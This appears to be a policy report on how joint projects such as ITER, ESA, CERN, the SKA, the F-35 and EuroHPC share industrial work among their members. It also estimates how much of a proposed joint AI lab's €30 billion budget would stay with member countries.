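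Union leaders in the building trades did understand what the federal law had done. Their members reliably turned up to support the Michigan plant, but there were few of them in that farming area, and construction workers expect to move on to another job. The plant's opponents lived there, and in August 2024 they replaced three members of the Marshall Township board who had supported it. In December 2025 Ford, the company behind the Michigan and Kentucky plants, announced that it would shift both away from electric vehicles and lay off many of the Kentucky workers.

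The timing is almost the reverse of ITER's, where suppliers lose their stake after delivering the last component. A programme's defenders are probably strongest while people are working on its orders, which is a fairly small fraction of a thirty-year project.

A report of cancelled projects doesn't seem to have changed the final House vote, though losing jobs might have mobilised people where the promise of them had not. Businesses cancelled or delayed $15.5 billion of clean energy projects between January and May 2025, and Republican districts lost the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Clean-Energy Project Cancellations Hit GOP Districts Hardest* (2025), published ten days before the vote.

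Pressure on behalf of one project worked better. When the Trump administration stopped paying out Energy Department loans in early 2025, Senator Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, helped restart payments for an aviation fuel plant in his state, Latitude Media reported. He later voted for the bill that cut the credits.

### How the administration closed USAID

USAID managed about $40 billion in 2023. American companies and charities ran many of its programmes, and American farmers supplied some of its food aid. Its supporters had long advertised these links to Congress, though Fleck and Kilby found that aid contracts had little effect on members' votes.

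The contractors lost most of their work before any such vote took place. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in development aid, and within days the State Department told contractors to stop work. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was cancelling about 5,200 contracts, or 83% of USAID's programmes. In July, the State Department took over the remaining programmes.

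Congress first voted on cutting foreign aid in June. By then many contractors had already laid off much of their staff, so their lobbyists could no longer warn of those job losses. In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion of foreign aid it had already approved. The bill passed narrowly, 51 to 48 in the Senate and 216 to 213 in the House.

Contractors had more success in court, but mainly over past work. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block an order requiring the government to pay nearly $2 billion for work contractors had finished. In September it let the administration withhold about $4 billion that Congress had approved for aid. Trump had announced this so late in the budget year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. A president could try the same with a payment to a joint laboratory, and even suppliers with allies in Congress would have little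 time to respond.

The contractors' location also hurt them. Many of the largest have their headquarters in or near Washington, where Democrats held nearly all the House seats in 2025. Those representatives opposed the closure from the start but had no influence over the administration.

### What farm states and churches saved

Food for Peace, which ships American crops to hungry countries, had better-placed defenders. In February 2025 Jerry Moran, a Republican senator from Kansas, complained publicly that the freeze was holding up $340 million of American-grown food, and the State Department soon allowed shipments to resume. Moran and other farm-state Republicans then proposed moving the programme to the Department of Agriculture. The White House requested no money for it in 2026, but Congress provided $1.2 billion, about a quarter less than before, and the Department of Agriculture took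 over running it.

Food aid accounts for less than 1% of what American farmers sell, so few of them depended on it. But farmers were already well organised, and Congress pays for Food for Peace through its agriculture bill, which farm-state members help to write. Those members could keep the food purchases without persuading anyone to save USAID as a whole, and they let the agency close. Similarly, Congress paid for American ITER parts in 2026 but sent the ITER Organization no cash.

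Two small manufacturers of peanut paste for severely malnourished children, Mana Nutrition in Georgia and Edesia in Rhode Island, had similar success. The administration cancelled their contracts in February 2025 and restored them within days, after news coverage of the children who would go without, but new orders took months to arrive. It is hard to tell how much the factories, rather than concern for the children, influenced the decision to restore the contracts.

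Universities in farm states fared worse. The administration ended most of a USAID network of agricultural research laboratories, and the University of Illinois announced that it would lay off the 30 people at its soybean laboratory. The network did not buy crops from American farmers, although its research helped farmers abroad and might eventually have helped those in the US.

The largest rescue had little to do with contracts. The White House asked Congress to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR, the HIV programme that President George W. Bush started in 2003, but Republican senators insisted on removing the cut from the July 2025 bill. In early 2026 Congress provided $9.4 billion for global health, more than twice the White House's request. PEPFAR buys drugs and services from American firms, but its most persistent Republican supporters have been evangelical Christians and former Bush staff,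 who defend it because it has saved millions of lives.

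## What does dividing the work cost, and are there cheaper rules?

In 2025, farmers and ethanol producers each saved the part of an American programme that mattered to them. A joint science project can gain similar defenders by dividing its work among its members, but the facility then usually costs more, and the members' legislatures have to provide the extra money.

The economist Keith Hartley, who has studied joint military aircraft, describes a rule of thumb that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft for 100, four partners would spend 200 in total, or 50 each. Seven would spend about 265, or 38 each. Every government still saves money by joining, which helps explain why governments keep joining even though the group spends far more than one country would. The rule comes from a small number of aircraft programmes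 and may not apply to a reactor.

### Two production lines for nine sectors

The extra cost is easiest to trace in ITER's vacuum vessel, which the members divided four ways. Europe and South Korea make the sectors, and India makes the shielding that fits inside their double walls. Russia and South Korea make the ports, through which heating and measuring equipment will reach the plasma.

Each sector of ITER's vacuum vessel has four segments and needs more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, with tolerances of less than a few millimetres, according to Newswise's *South Korea completes delivery of ITER vacuum vessel sectors*. Two groups of companies on different continents each had to buy the equipment, train the welders and learn to meet French nuclear safety rules.

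The cost of making each unit usually falls as a factory gains practice, and dividing the work loses some of that saving. As an invented example, suppose the first sector costs 100, and the cost per sector falls by 10% each time a factory doubles the number it has made. One factory would make all nine sectors for about 729. Two factories making five and four would spend about 790 in total, or 8% more. If equipping each factory costs another 100, the gap grows to 19%. The effect would be larger for the magnet cable, which six members made.

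Dividing the vessel also created more places where one country's work has to fit another's. Indian shielding blocks go inside Korean and Italian sectors, so a late delivery or a small change to the wall can delay a factory in another country. A single manufacturer would have subcontractors too, but it could settle such problems under its own contracts.

Having two production lines did help in one respect, because ITER could move work between them. South Korea was originally responsible for only two of the nine sectors, and ITER gave it two more when the European work fell behind. South Korea delivered its first sector in 2020, while Europe finished its last in October 2026, and a single European factory making all nine would probably still not be done.

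### Faults that division did not cause

The vessel's most expensive known problem arose when manufacturers welded the four segments of a sector together, and it had little to do with dividing the work. The steel deformed more than the specification allowed. World Nuclear News reported in *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* that the edges where sectors were to meet no longer matched, and the automated welding tools could not work properly.

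ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* describes the repair as filling the "valleys" and shaving the "hills" along the edge of a 440-tonne sector. Filling the valleys on one sector would take about 24 kilograms of metal, but engineers planned to deposit about 75 kilograms and machine it back to the right shape because that was simpler. ITER explained that all nine sectors, Korean and European, had the problem to some degree because their manufacturers used the same welding techniques. A single company would probably have made the same mistake on all of them.

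The second major fault was in the thermal shield, which lies between the vessel and the magnets. Its cooling pipes corroded and cracked. South Korea supplied the whole shield, so the fault did not come from dividing its manufacture among members. Workers had to replace every pipe. They also had to machine two millimetres off the panels where the old pipes had been. Assembly of the affected modules did not resume until September 2024. ITER's management estimated that year that its new schedule would add about €5 billion to the project's cost, partly because of these repairs.

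Much of the increase in the American share also came from the reactor's novelty. The Department of Energy attributed the increase partly to hardware estimates that rose as engineers developed the designs, according to Fusion Power Associates' *GAO Completes ITER Review* (2014). The members had divided up and priced the reactor before they knew its design in detail. Dividing the work made this problem worse. GAO found that the department could not set a reliable cost and schedule for the American parts, partly because they depended on an unreliable international schedule.

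| Problem at ITER | Main cause | Could one central buyer have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of equipment and training for the sectors | Division | Yes, but probably with later delivery |
| Parts from several countries that must fit together | Division | Partly |
| Misshapen sector edges | Welding methods on a new design | Probably not |
| Cracked pipes in the thermal shield | Manufacturing | Not by changing how members shared the work |
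| Rising estimates for American parts | Unfinished designs and a slipping schedule | Partly |

No public study estimates how much each of these causes contributed to ITER's cost overruns. The vessel's history suggests that dividing the work added a steady extra cost, while novelty and poor manufacturing caused the worst surprises.

### A manager who did not hold the contracts

The ITER Organization is responsible for the reactor's design and for its safety under French law, but most manufacturers have their contracts with a Domestic Agency. If the central engineers want to move a pipe, the agency has to pay its supplier for the change but earns no extra credit, because the members fixed the value of the part years before. The agency therefore has good reason to argue that the change is unnecessary, and under the original arrangements the ITER Organization had little power to overrule it.

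In 2013 a team led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reviewed ITER's management. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, the team warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". It made 11 recommendations, including replacing the director general and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half.

Some of this was bad management that could also happen in a single-country project. But Fusion Power Associates reported that the ITER Council's reforms covered the Domestic Agencies and the Council itself as well as the central organisation. ITER also said its action plan had to improve coordination with the seven agencies.

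The Council appointed Bernard Bigot as director general in March 2015 and endorsed the plan, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Bigot received more authority over technical decisions that affected the agencies. He also received a reserve fund to compensate them for design changes, so the central engineers could move the pipe without leaving one country to pay for it.

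*The European Contribution to ITER* (2018), an evaluation for the European Commission by Le Den, Adamsen and colleagues, describes an important turnaround from mid-2015. The members kept the same treaty and still contributed mostly in kind, which suggests that a good part of the earlier waste came from the rules on who could decide and who had to pay. Governments can change those rules without taking work away from any member's factories. The turnaround had limits, though, since the welding and corrosion problems came to light later.

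The same evaluation gives a rough cost for running a separate agency. The Commission expected Europe to spend €3.0 billion on in-kind contributions from 2021 to 2035, in 2008 values, and €0.8 billion on administering Fusion for Energy, or 27 cents of administration for every euro of parts. Only some of that administrative cost comes from dividing the work, because Fusion for Energy has other duties, including joint projects with Japan, and a central buyer would need staff too. But six other agencies also have their own engineers, lawyers and buyers.

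### The case against geographic return

ESA signs contracts centrally, but its rule on matching each country's work to its payments still limits whom it and its main contractors can hire. Foust's *Europe turns to competition to improve its launch industry’s competitiveness* reports complaints from a conference in November 2023. Pierre Godart, who ran the German arm of ArianeGroup, the main contractor for Ariane 6, said, "I cannot choose my supplier. It is decided." He could not replace suppliers even when they performed badly. Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency, said at the same event that some Ariane 6 suppliers with guaranteed work had raised their prices by up to 60%.

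The 60% figure that critics often repeat is the top of a range for some suppliers, so it is a poor guide to the price of a rocket. If the suppliers of a tenth of the rocket's value all raised their prices by 60%, the rocket would cost 6% more. Inflation was also high in those years. ESA's members agreed in 2023 to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year. But the rocket also flies rarely and is not reusable, so it would have trouble competing with SpaceX under any purchasing rule.

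In his 2024 report to the EU on competitiveness, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, went further than Baptiste and recommended abolishing geographic return so that European industry would be less fragmented. Enrico Letta, in his report to the EU that year, only asked ESA to consider narrowing the rule's scope. *Building a European Competitive Edge in Space* (Des Dorides, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) quotes both.

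Free competition would probably bring France more work because it has Europe's most established rocket industry, according to ISS Tracker's *Diverging priorities shape opening day of ESA Ministerial 2025*. France's criticism of the current rule could still be right, but smaller countries have reason to be suspicious of it.

There seems to be no credible public estimate of what geographic return costs ESA overall. Zervos (2018), in *European Policies and the Space Industry Value Chain*, explains that ESA publishes only the data that all its members agree to release. He reports that in 2005 ESA awarded about as many contracts by direct negotiation as by open competition, and issued more than 2,300 notices changing existing contracts. Weak competition and frequent renegotiation are likely to raise prices. But Europe has very few companies that can build a large satellite, so ESA would sometimes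 have only one serious bidder even without the rule.

### Would the money arrive without it?

Defenders of geographic return mostly accept that it costs something, but argue that governments would pledge less without it. Walther Pelzer, head of the German space agency, told the 2023 conference that abolishing the rule would be the best way to "crash ESA". The industry association Eurospace, in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, complains of fragmentation and heavy controls, but says it is hard to imagine what could replace the public funding that the rule secures. Smaller and newer members have the most to lose from abolishing the rule, because their companies would often lose contracts to French, German and Italian ones.

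If the rule raised all of ESA's costs by 15% (an invented figure), €115 with the rule would buy as much as €100 without it. Dropping the rule would then leave ESA worse off if pledges fell by more than 13%. Members raised their pledges by 31% in 2025 and Britain cut its own by 9%, so a 13% change is well within the normal range. The rule could therefore be worth keeping even if dropping it wouldn't make every small country leave.

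The need to divide work by country depends on governments being free to choose what they pay. The EU buys navigation and observation satellites from its own budget without promising each country a matching share of the work, and a member that gets little work cannot respond by withholding its part of that budget. At ESA, a government in that position can pledge less to the optional programmes.

In December 2024 a team from ESA, industry and member governments recommended keeping the rule and simplifying it. According to European Spaceflight, the team wanted ESA to track return in fewer categories and use broader programmes, which would make it easier to balance work across projects.

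### What "fair contribution" became

ESA had meanwhile begun to test a looser rule, which it calls "fair contribution". De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* calls it "fair return", but ESA uses that phrase for geographic return itself.

Space Intel Report wrote in June 2024 that ESA would try fair contribution on selected pilot projects, and the European Launcher Challenge became the main one. Governments normally pledge money first, and ESA then finds work for their companies. Payload's *ESA Launches its Launcher Challenge* explains that under fair contribution, ESA holds the competition first and governments contribute according to how well their companies did. The winners can choose suppliers wherever they like. If a German rocket company bought a tenth of its parts in Austria, Austria would in principle pay about a tenth of the bill.

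The obvious weakness is that Austria might refuse to pay once its company has the order. According to Payload's *ESA Selects Finalists For European Launch Challenge*, each rocket's home government was expected to provide the money, so ESA largely avoided that problem. But this arrangement also gave governments, rather than ESA's judges, the final say over who won.

The Space Review's *Liftoff for European launch startups* reported that ESA had expected enough money to fund two of the five companies fully and perhaps one or two others in part, but that the pledges could cover all or nearly all of them. Yohann Leroy, head of the French company MaiaSpace, had said the European market could support at most two such companies. Daniel Metzler of Isar Aerospace, the German company that makes Spectrum, disagreed and said he could sell every rocket almost 20 times over.

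If Leroy is right, the pilot let each company buy parts cheaply, but member countries paid for at least two rockets too many. Under ordinary geographic return, ESA might have funded one or two rockets with parts from ten countries. It isn't clear which approach would waste more money.

In February 2026 the British rocket company Orbex announced that it was going into administration and left the competition, according to ESA's *European Launcher Challenge*. Britain had pledged €144 million to the programme but assigned only €21.7 million to Orbex and €10 million to the German company RFA, whose rocket is due to fly from Shetland. By late August, Britain had still not decided how to use most of its money. A government that allocated its money according to the competition's results could have moved it to one of the remaining companies within weeks.

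On 27 August, ESA signed the first three contracts, worth €543.6 million in total (European Spaceflight's *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*).

| Company | Money assigned by governments in 2025 (€ million) | Contract in August 2026 (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Isar Aerospace | 205.7 | 197.8 |
| RFA | 190.5 | 186.9 |
| PLD Space | 169.1 | 158.9 |

The contracts came to 96% of what governments had assigned to the three rockets, so the final round of bidding barely changed how the money was divided. Each company must still reach orbit by the end of 2027 before ESA starts supporting its launches, and must raise at least 40% of the cost of any upgrade privately.

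MaiaSpace still had no contract in mid-November. Parsonson (2026) reported in *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* that MaiaSpace is the only one of the four remaining companies that wants ESA's support entirely as launch orders, which has complicated the negotiations.

The pilot has not tested whether governments will pay for a competition that their own companies might lose.

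### CERN gives some losing bidders a second chance

CERN pays less to provide its members with industrial return. Like ESA, it compares each country's share of recent contracts with the share of the budget that country contributes, but it does not guarantee any country a minimum.

For most large purchases of equipment, CERN asks for bids and looks for the lowest one that meets the specification. If that bid comes from a country that already gets a good return, bidders from countries with low returns can win the contract by matching its price, provided their own bids were within 20% of the lowest. Suppose a French company bids 1 million Swiss francs and a company from a country with a low return bids 1.15 million. The second company can win by cutting its price to 1 million. If it refuses, and no other eligible company accepts, the French company gets the order.

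The rule probably costs CERN a little, even though it pays 1 million francs either way. A company that expects a second chance has less reason to make its best offer at the start, and a French company that has lost this way several times may stop bidding. But the extra cost should be small compared with that of building a second factory, and CERN keeps a direct contract with a supplier that has agreed to a competitive price.

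The rule also creates few committed defenders in industry. A company can't plan around an order when it only might be allowed to match a rival's bid, and some countries remain below their share for years. When Austria's science minister tried to withdraw the country from CERN in 2009, physicists led the resistance. CERN can manage with weak support from industry because it has strong support from researchers, which a project with fewer users might not have.

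### The Square Kilometre Array promises part of the money back

The Square Kilometre Array Observatory is building two large radio telescopes, in South Africa and Australia. Under its work-share rule, called "fair work return", it aims to give each member's industry contracts worth at least about 70% of the country's contribution to construction. A member that pays €100 million can expect at least about €70 million of work, and the observatory has more freedom in how it spends the rest.

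Members first said which parts of the telescopes their industries wanted to make, and the observatory negotiated a division that gave each country roughly its share. It then invited bids from companies in the country or countries assigned to each part. This limits competition, since a Dutch company can't bid for work reserved for Italy. But the observatory buys most of the equipment with members' money and manages the contracts itself, so its engineers have more control than ITER's did before 2015. It also has less reason than ITER to order the same difficult part from six countries.

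Companies know early what they are likely to build, which should make them useful defenders when a parliament decides whether to pay for construction. But their early involvement does not guarantee that a country will join. New Zealand's researchers and companies had helped design the observatory's computing, yet in 2019 the government decided against full membership because it did not think the benefits justified the cost. By then the design work was nearly finished, and no large construction order was at risk.

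### The F-35 offers only the right to compete

Eight other countries originally helped the United States develop the F-35 fighter aircraft. The partners agreed that none would receive a fixed share of the work. Their companies could compete for orders from Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, and its large subcontractors, which would choose the best value in price, quality and delivery. But governments pressed for more certainty, and Lockheed Martin reserved some work for partner countries' companies that could meet its target price.

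Even this weaker promise helped keep Canada in the programme. Justin Trudeau won the 2015 election after promising not to buy the F-35, but his government kept paying the annual partnership fee, largely because leaving would have ended Canadian companies' right to bid. The fee was easy to defend because it was small compared with the contracts those companies were winning and kept open the option of buying on a partner's terms. In 2023 the government ordered 88 of the aircraft. Italy had a much larger stake, including its own assembly line, but still cut its planned order from 131 aircraft to 90 in 2012.

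When the United States removed Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, Turkish companies were making more than 900 parts for the aircraft. The Pentagon expected that replacing these suppliers would cost at least $500 million. Lockheed Martin could place the orders elsewhere, which ITER could not do with Russia's magnet.

The F-35 was expensive despite competition for contracts. American auditors put the cost of developing and buying it at $233 billion in 2001 and almost $400 billion in 2012, although the planned number of aircraft had fallen. One important reason was that the Pentagon started production long before testing was complete, so it had to modify aircraft it had already bought. As at ITER, an unfinished design caused problems that no rule for dividing the work could have prevented.

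| Rule | What a member's industry can expect | Likely extra cost | Domestic constituency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER's in-kind contributions | Particular parts | High | Strong for each part until delivery |
| ESA's geographic return | Work close to the country's share of payments | Moderate, but nobody has measured it | Broad, and renewed with each programme |
| ESA's fair contribution | Support for a winning company from its home government | Low for parts, high if members fund too many rivals | Strong for one national company |
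| CERN's preference | A second chance at the lowest price | Low | Weak in industry |
| Square Kilometre Array | About 70% of construction payments | Low to moderate | Fairly strong during construction |
| F-35 | The right to compete | Low | Strong where companies win, weak elsewhere |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has built the same facility under two different rules. The Square Kilometre Array's rule looks like the best compromise for a project that needs support from industry. It gives every government something to show at home and leaves the central organisation in charge of its suppliers. Nobody knows yet how well that support would hold if a member tried to leave during construction.

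### How overruns create opponents

Members have too little reason to avoid delaying one another. Suppose a late part holds up ITER's assembly for a year, and the central organisation has to keep its roughly 1,100 staff for an extra year. At an assumed €150,000 each, they cost about €164 million. If the member responsible for the part has a one-eleventh share, it pays about €15 million and the others pay €149 million. Its manufacturer may even gain if its government pays for the extra months of work. This resembles the problem in Weingast's model of Congress, where each district counts all of its own benefit but only a small part of the cost.

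Cutting a contribution saves a country money that year, but it can delay parts that other countries are waiting for. Their legislatures then receive a larger bill for a delay they didn't cause, which gives critics in those countries a better argument. Rising cost was one of the US Senate's main arguments against ITER.

When a part made at home runs over budget, its supplier gets more money and has more reason to defend the project. But if the research budget is fixed, that money comes from other laboratories, which may not have opposed the project at its original price. The Superconducting Super Collider's estimated cost rose from about $6 billion in 1989 to around $11 billion in 1993, the year Congress cancelled it.

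Suppliers can also make overruns harder to fix. The cheapest remedy may be to close one of two production lines or move work to a better factory abroad. The companies and legislators won over by dividing the work will fight that as hard as they would fight withdrawal. South Korea was able to take over two of Europe's seven vacuum vessel sectors because the European companies were late and still had five to build. If it had taken all seven, Europe would have been paying for a vessel that none of its factories were making.

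## What work could a joint AI lab share among its members?

Four of ITER's members could share the work of building its vacuum vessel because each had companies able to do part of it. A joint AI lab, meaning a laboratory that several states own or fund to develop or study advanced AI, would have fewer options for dividing work among its members. Its biggest purchase would be specialised chips, and very few countries have a company that can supply them.

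### What the proposals offer members

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites the Simon Institute's count of 14 proposals and three existing projects. Some would test AI models for safety, while others would build frontier models, the most capable kind.

*CERN for AI*, published in 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is the proposal with the clearest budget. The proposed lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years and employ 3,000 people. Researchers would work mainly at one "talent hub", and up to five campuses would house 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each combining two AI processors with an ordinary one.

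A follow-up, the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025), suggests Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members alongside EU countries. The EU, national governments and companies would fund the lab, and countries that host a campus could pay extra, for instance by financing their own infrastructure.

This follow-up comes closer to discussing industrial return than the other proposals. It would spread less sensitive research through partner institutions and computing hubs, so that several members host some of the work. But it warns that governments with too much influence over research funding might favour their own industries, and its funding plan doesn't tie contracts to members' contributions. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, suggest other benefits for members, through a shareholder system that pays dividends from commercial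 models and shares datasets and research.

Other proposals are motivated by concerns about sovereignty or safety. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Robinson, Segerie et al., 2025) proposes that mid-sized "bridge powers" develop frontier models together by pooling computing capacity, data and talent. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. A *Taipei Times* article (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", a public-private lab that would give its models away. Airbus divides the production of its aircraft among factories in several countries, but the article uses it mainly as an example of governments pooling money and talent.

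PYMNTS reports that Duncan Cass-Beggs, Matthew da Mota and Abhiram Reddy of Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation studied a joint lab as a response to the risks of highly advanced AI. A lab with that purpose would presumably have more safety testing to share among its members than one built to compete with American companies.

Project Tapestry, the newest proposal, would divide the work most widely. It is a test of whether institutions in several countries can develop a frontier-scale model together. The AI Alliance, a non-profit group that IBM and Meta founded, published a planning report for the project in 2026. AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global Coalition* lists participants from Switzerland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Miles Brundage's version of a CERN for AI could also be physically decentralised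 (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

### How EuroHPC shares costs and computing time

Europe already has a partnership that buys large computers jointly. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body with 38 participating states. It has deployed 12 supercomputers, and in July 2026 it invited bids for AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training and running AI models.

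The EU pays part of the cost of each machine and receives a matching share of its computing time. The first two rows below come from EuroHPC's 2021 regulation on EUR-Lex, and the third comes from *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026).

| Type of machine | Most the EU pays | Who pays the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest supercomputers | 50% of purchase and running costs | The host country, or a group of countries |
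| Mid-range supercomputers | 35% of purchase and running costs | The host country, or a group of countries |
| AI gigafactories | 17% of the computing equipment | Governments at least match the EU, and companies pay the remainder and all running costs |

EuroHPC's governing board chooses supercomputer hosts on technical quality, cost and experience. A candidate must also prove that its government will pay its share. After winning a machine, a country must wait at least five years to compete for another of the same kind, which spreads the machines among countries without a formula for contracts.

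EuroHPC comes close to guaranteeing industrial return for its research grants. A government can direct its contribution to applicants on its own territory, and it has a veto over how EuroHPC uses that money. For supercomputers, the rules allow EuroHPC to favour technology developed in the EU, but they don't reserve any work for firms in the host country.

In the gigafactory programme too, a state pays only for a site on its own territory, according to EuroHPC JU. If no site there wins, the state pays nothing, but it can still buy computing time from the winners. Governments similarly favoured rockets from their own countries in ESA's Launcher Challenge.

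EuroHPC counts chips, networking, racks and software towards the public share, but not buildings or general utilities. A government's contribution therefore goes towards the equipment its own firms are least able to supply. The contribution still helps local builders, because the companies running the site have to put up a building for the chips.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes plans for up to seven gigafactories in at least seven countries. Preliminary figures in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) show how much of the money is still uncertain.

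| Size | Number of sites | EU money per site now (€ million) | EU money per site from the next budget (€ million) | Minimum processors per site at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 4 | 100 | 400 | 75,000 |
| Large | 3 | 200 | 800 | 100,000 |

The EU's share totals €5 billion, and matching payments from governments would double it. *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026) also puts the public money at "up to €10 billion". Only a fifth of the EU's share comes from its current budget, and the rest depends on the budget that starts in 2028.

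Eighteen EU countries signed the joint purchasing agreement, Agence Europe reports. Some were slow to secure funding even for sites in their own countries. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to February 2027 so that all governments could finish their budget procedures (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)).

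The gigafactories would cost about €30 billion, including the €20 billion that EuroHPC expects from companies. That is as much as the lab that the Centre for Future Generations proposes. EuroHPC can spread the money over seven countries because each site serves its own users. A lab that wanted to train one very large model would have to persuade some of those countries to pay for a machine in another country.

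### The work a lab could divide

| Work | Who could supply it | How long it lasts | How easily the lab could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre construction | Building and electrical firms in most countries | Up to 18 months, and up to a year for an expansion | Hardly at all once building starts |
| Electricity | Power companies near the site | As long as the site runs | Only by moving the site |
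| Chips and networking | Nvidia, AMD and a few others | A large order about every four years | Only among those few suppliers |
| Cloud services | Large American companies and smaller European ones | Several years per contract | Fairly easily, at some cost |
| Data | Universities, publishers and public bodies | A few years per contract | Easily, except for national records |
| Software | Firms and universities in most countries | Continuous | Easily |
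| Safety testing | Government AI institutes, universities and specialist firms | As long as the lab develops models | Easily for open research, hardly for secret work |
| Staff posts | Researchers and engineers from any member | Usually several years | Easily for one post, hardly for a whole team |
| Access to models | The lab | As long as the lab runs them | Any member can use them online |

Construction is the largest item that most members' firms could compete for, but it can't go to every member. Chips constantly exchange data at high speed during training, so splitting them among many distant sites slows training badly. The Centre for Future Generations therefore sets a limit of five campuses. It also warns against spreading money thinly, citing a European project in which 16 countries were to share less than €100 million for language models. Such a project gives every member work but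 is very unlikely to produce a competitive model.

A lab can't divide the production of advanced chips among its members as ITER divided the production of its magnet cable. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with three American companies, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. EuroHPC encourages bidders to consider European chips, especially in the second phase, but only where they are competitive. A lab could become a first customer for European chip designers, but it would risk training its models on slower hardware.

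Cloud services are easier to move, and European companies want more of the work. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to exclude consortia dominated by large non-European cloud companies. EuroHPC's June plans required a coordinator under European control but allowed those companies to be major customers. A joint lab with members outside Europe would have to decide whose companies count as domestic.

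Work on data, software and testing could go to almost any member, but each contract would be small. An EU call in April 2026 offered up to €12.5 million over three years for a service supplying open web data (ERA Portal Austria (2026)). The lab would need 80 contracts of that size to spend €1 billion. Testing also becomes harder to distribute as models become more dangerous, because every outside institution with access is another place where someone could steal the model.

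### Where €30 billion would go

The Centre for Future Generations based its budget on 2024 prices: €65,000 for each GB200 unit, €14 million for buildings and cooling per megawatt of computing equipment, and an average of €500,000 a year per employee. It listed €1.5 billion for electricity, but its own assumptions about consumption and price give about €0.9 billion. The example below uses the lower figure and scales the whole budget to €30 billion.

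The third column is a rough estimate of how much the members' firms and residents could win if no member had a leading chip industry.

| Cost | Amount (€ billion) | Share that stays with members | Amount that stays (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12.6 | 5% | 0.6 |
| Networking | 4.9 | 25% | 1.2 |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | 6.3 | 80% | 5.0 |
| Staff | 4.4 | 90% | 4.0 |
| Other running costs | 1.0 | 80% | 0.8 |
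| Electricity | 0.8 | 100% | 0.8 |
| Total | 30.0 | 41% | 12.4 |

Members would get back about €12.4 billion, or 41%. More cautious or generous guesses range from about a third to a half. By comparison, the United States has spent 75% to 80% of its ITER money at home.

The gigafactory plans suggest that prices may have risen since 2024. They imply spending about €30 billion on processors equivalent to at least 600,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, or €50,000 per H100 equivalent. At the Centre's prices, each would cost roughly €30,000, including the building. The gap may be smaller if bidders offer more than the minimum number of processors. But if chips and networking cost twice as much as in the table, the same lab would need €47.5 billion, and the members' share would fall to 30%. Every member would pay more, but their countries would gain little extra work.

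### Why a coefficient near 1 is out of reach

ESA's return coefficient excludes spending on the agency's own staff. Excluding salaries as well, the lab would award €25.6 billion in contracts, of which members' firms would win about €8.4 billion, or 33%.

The members' average return coefficient, weighted by what each pays, always equals the share of all contracts that their firms win. For the joint lab, that average would be 0.33, so one country could reach 1 only if others fell below 0.33. ESA can aim for 0.98 because European firms can build most of what it buys.

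Weighting contracts by technological interest, as ESA does, would lower the average further, because most of the work the lab's members would win is construction. If building and electricity contracts counted at half their value (an invented weight), the average would fall to about 0.25.

If the lab left chips and other foreign purchases out of the calculation, every member could have a coefficient of 1 while receiving only 28 cents of contracts for every euro it paid.

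Admitting the United States would not solve the problem for the other members. Suppose it joined and paid 20% of the cost, and its companies won all the chip and networking orders that other members' firms could not fill. American firms would have 61% of the contracts and a coefficient of about 3, while the other members would average 0.41. To bring everyone close to 1, the United States would have to pay about 61%. Few governments would want it to pay that much of the cost of a lab meant to reduce their dependence on American technology.

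The average also doesn't show the large gap between hosts and other members. Suppose 20 countries take part, and five of them host one campus each. Each host's firms win the contracts to build, power and run its campus, and all 20 members share the small amount of chip and networking work equally. The table compares equal payments with a rule like EuroHPC's, under which each host first pays half the cost of its own campus.

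| Rule and member | Pays (€ billion) | Its firms win (€ billion) | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments: host | 1.50 | 1.41 | 1.10 |
| Equal payments: other member | 1.50 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Host pays half its campus: host | 3.42 | 1.41 | 0.48 |
| Host pays half its campus: other member | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

If all members paid equally, a member without a campus would pay €1.5 billion and its firms would get €90 million of contracts. EuroHPC's rule would make this fairer mainly by reducing that member's payment, since its firms would still get very little work. The rule would also more than double what each host pays, so governments might compete less eagerly to host a campus unless they got something besides construction in return.

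### Computing time, models and posts instead of contracts

A EuroHPC host country that pays for half of a supercomputer gets half of its computing time, regardless of who made the chips. Researchers elsewhere in the EU can apply for the EU's share, which is free for publicly funded research and some small companies. EuroHPC mostly awards this time through peer review, so a country with few strong applicants may get little of it. The board monitors how much each country uses and can offer extra training to those that fall behind.

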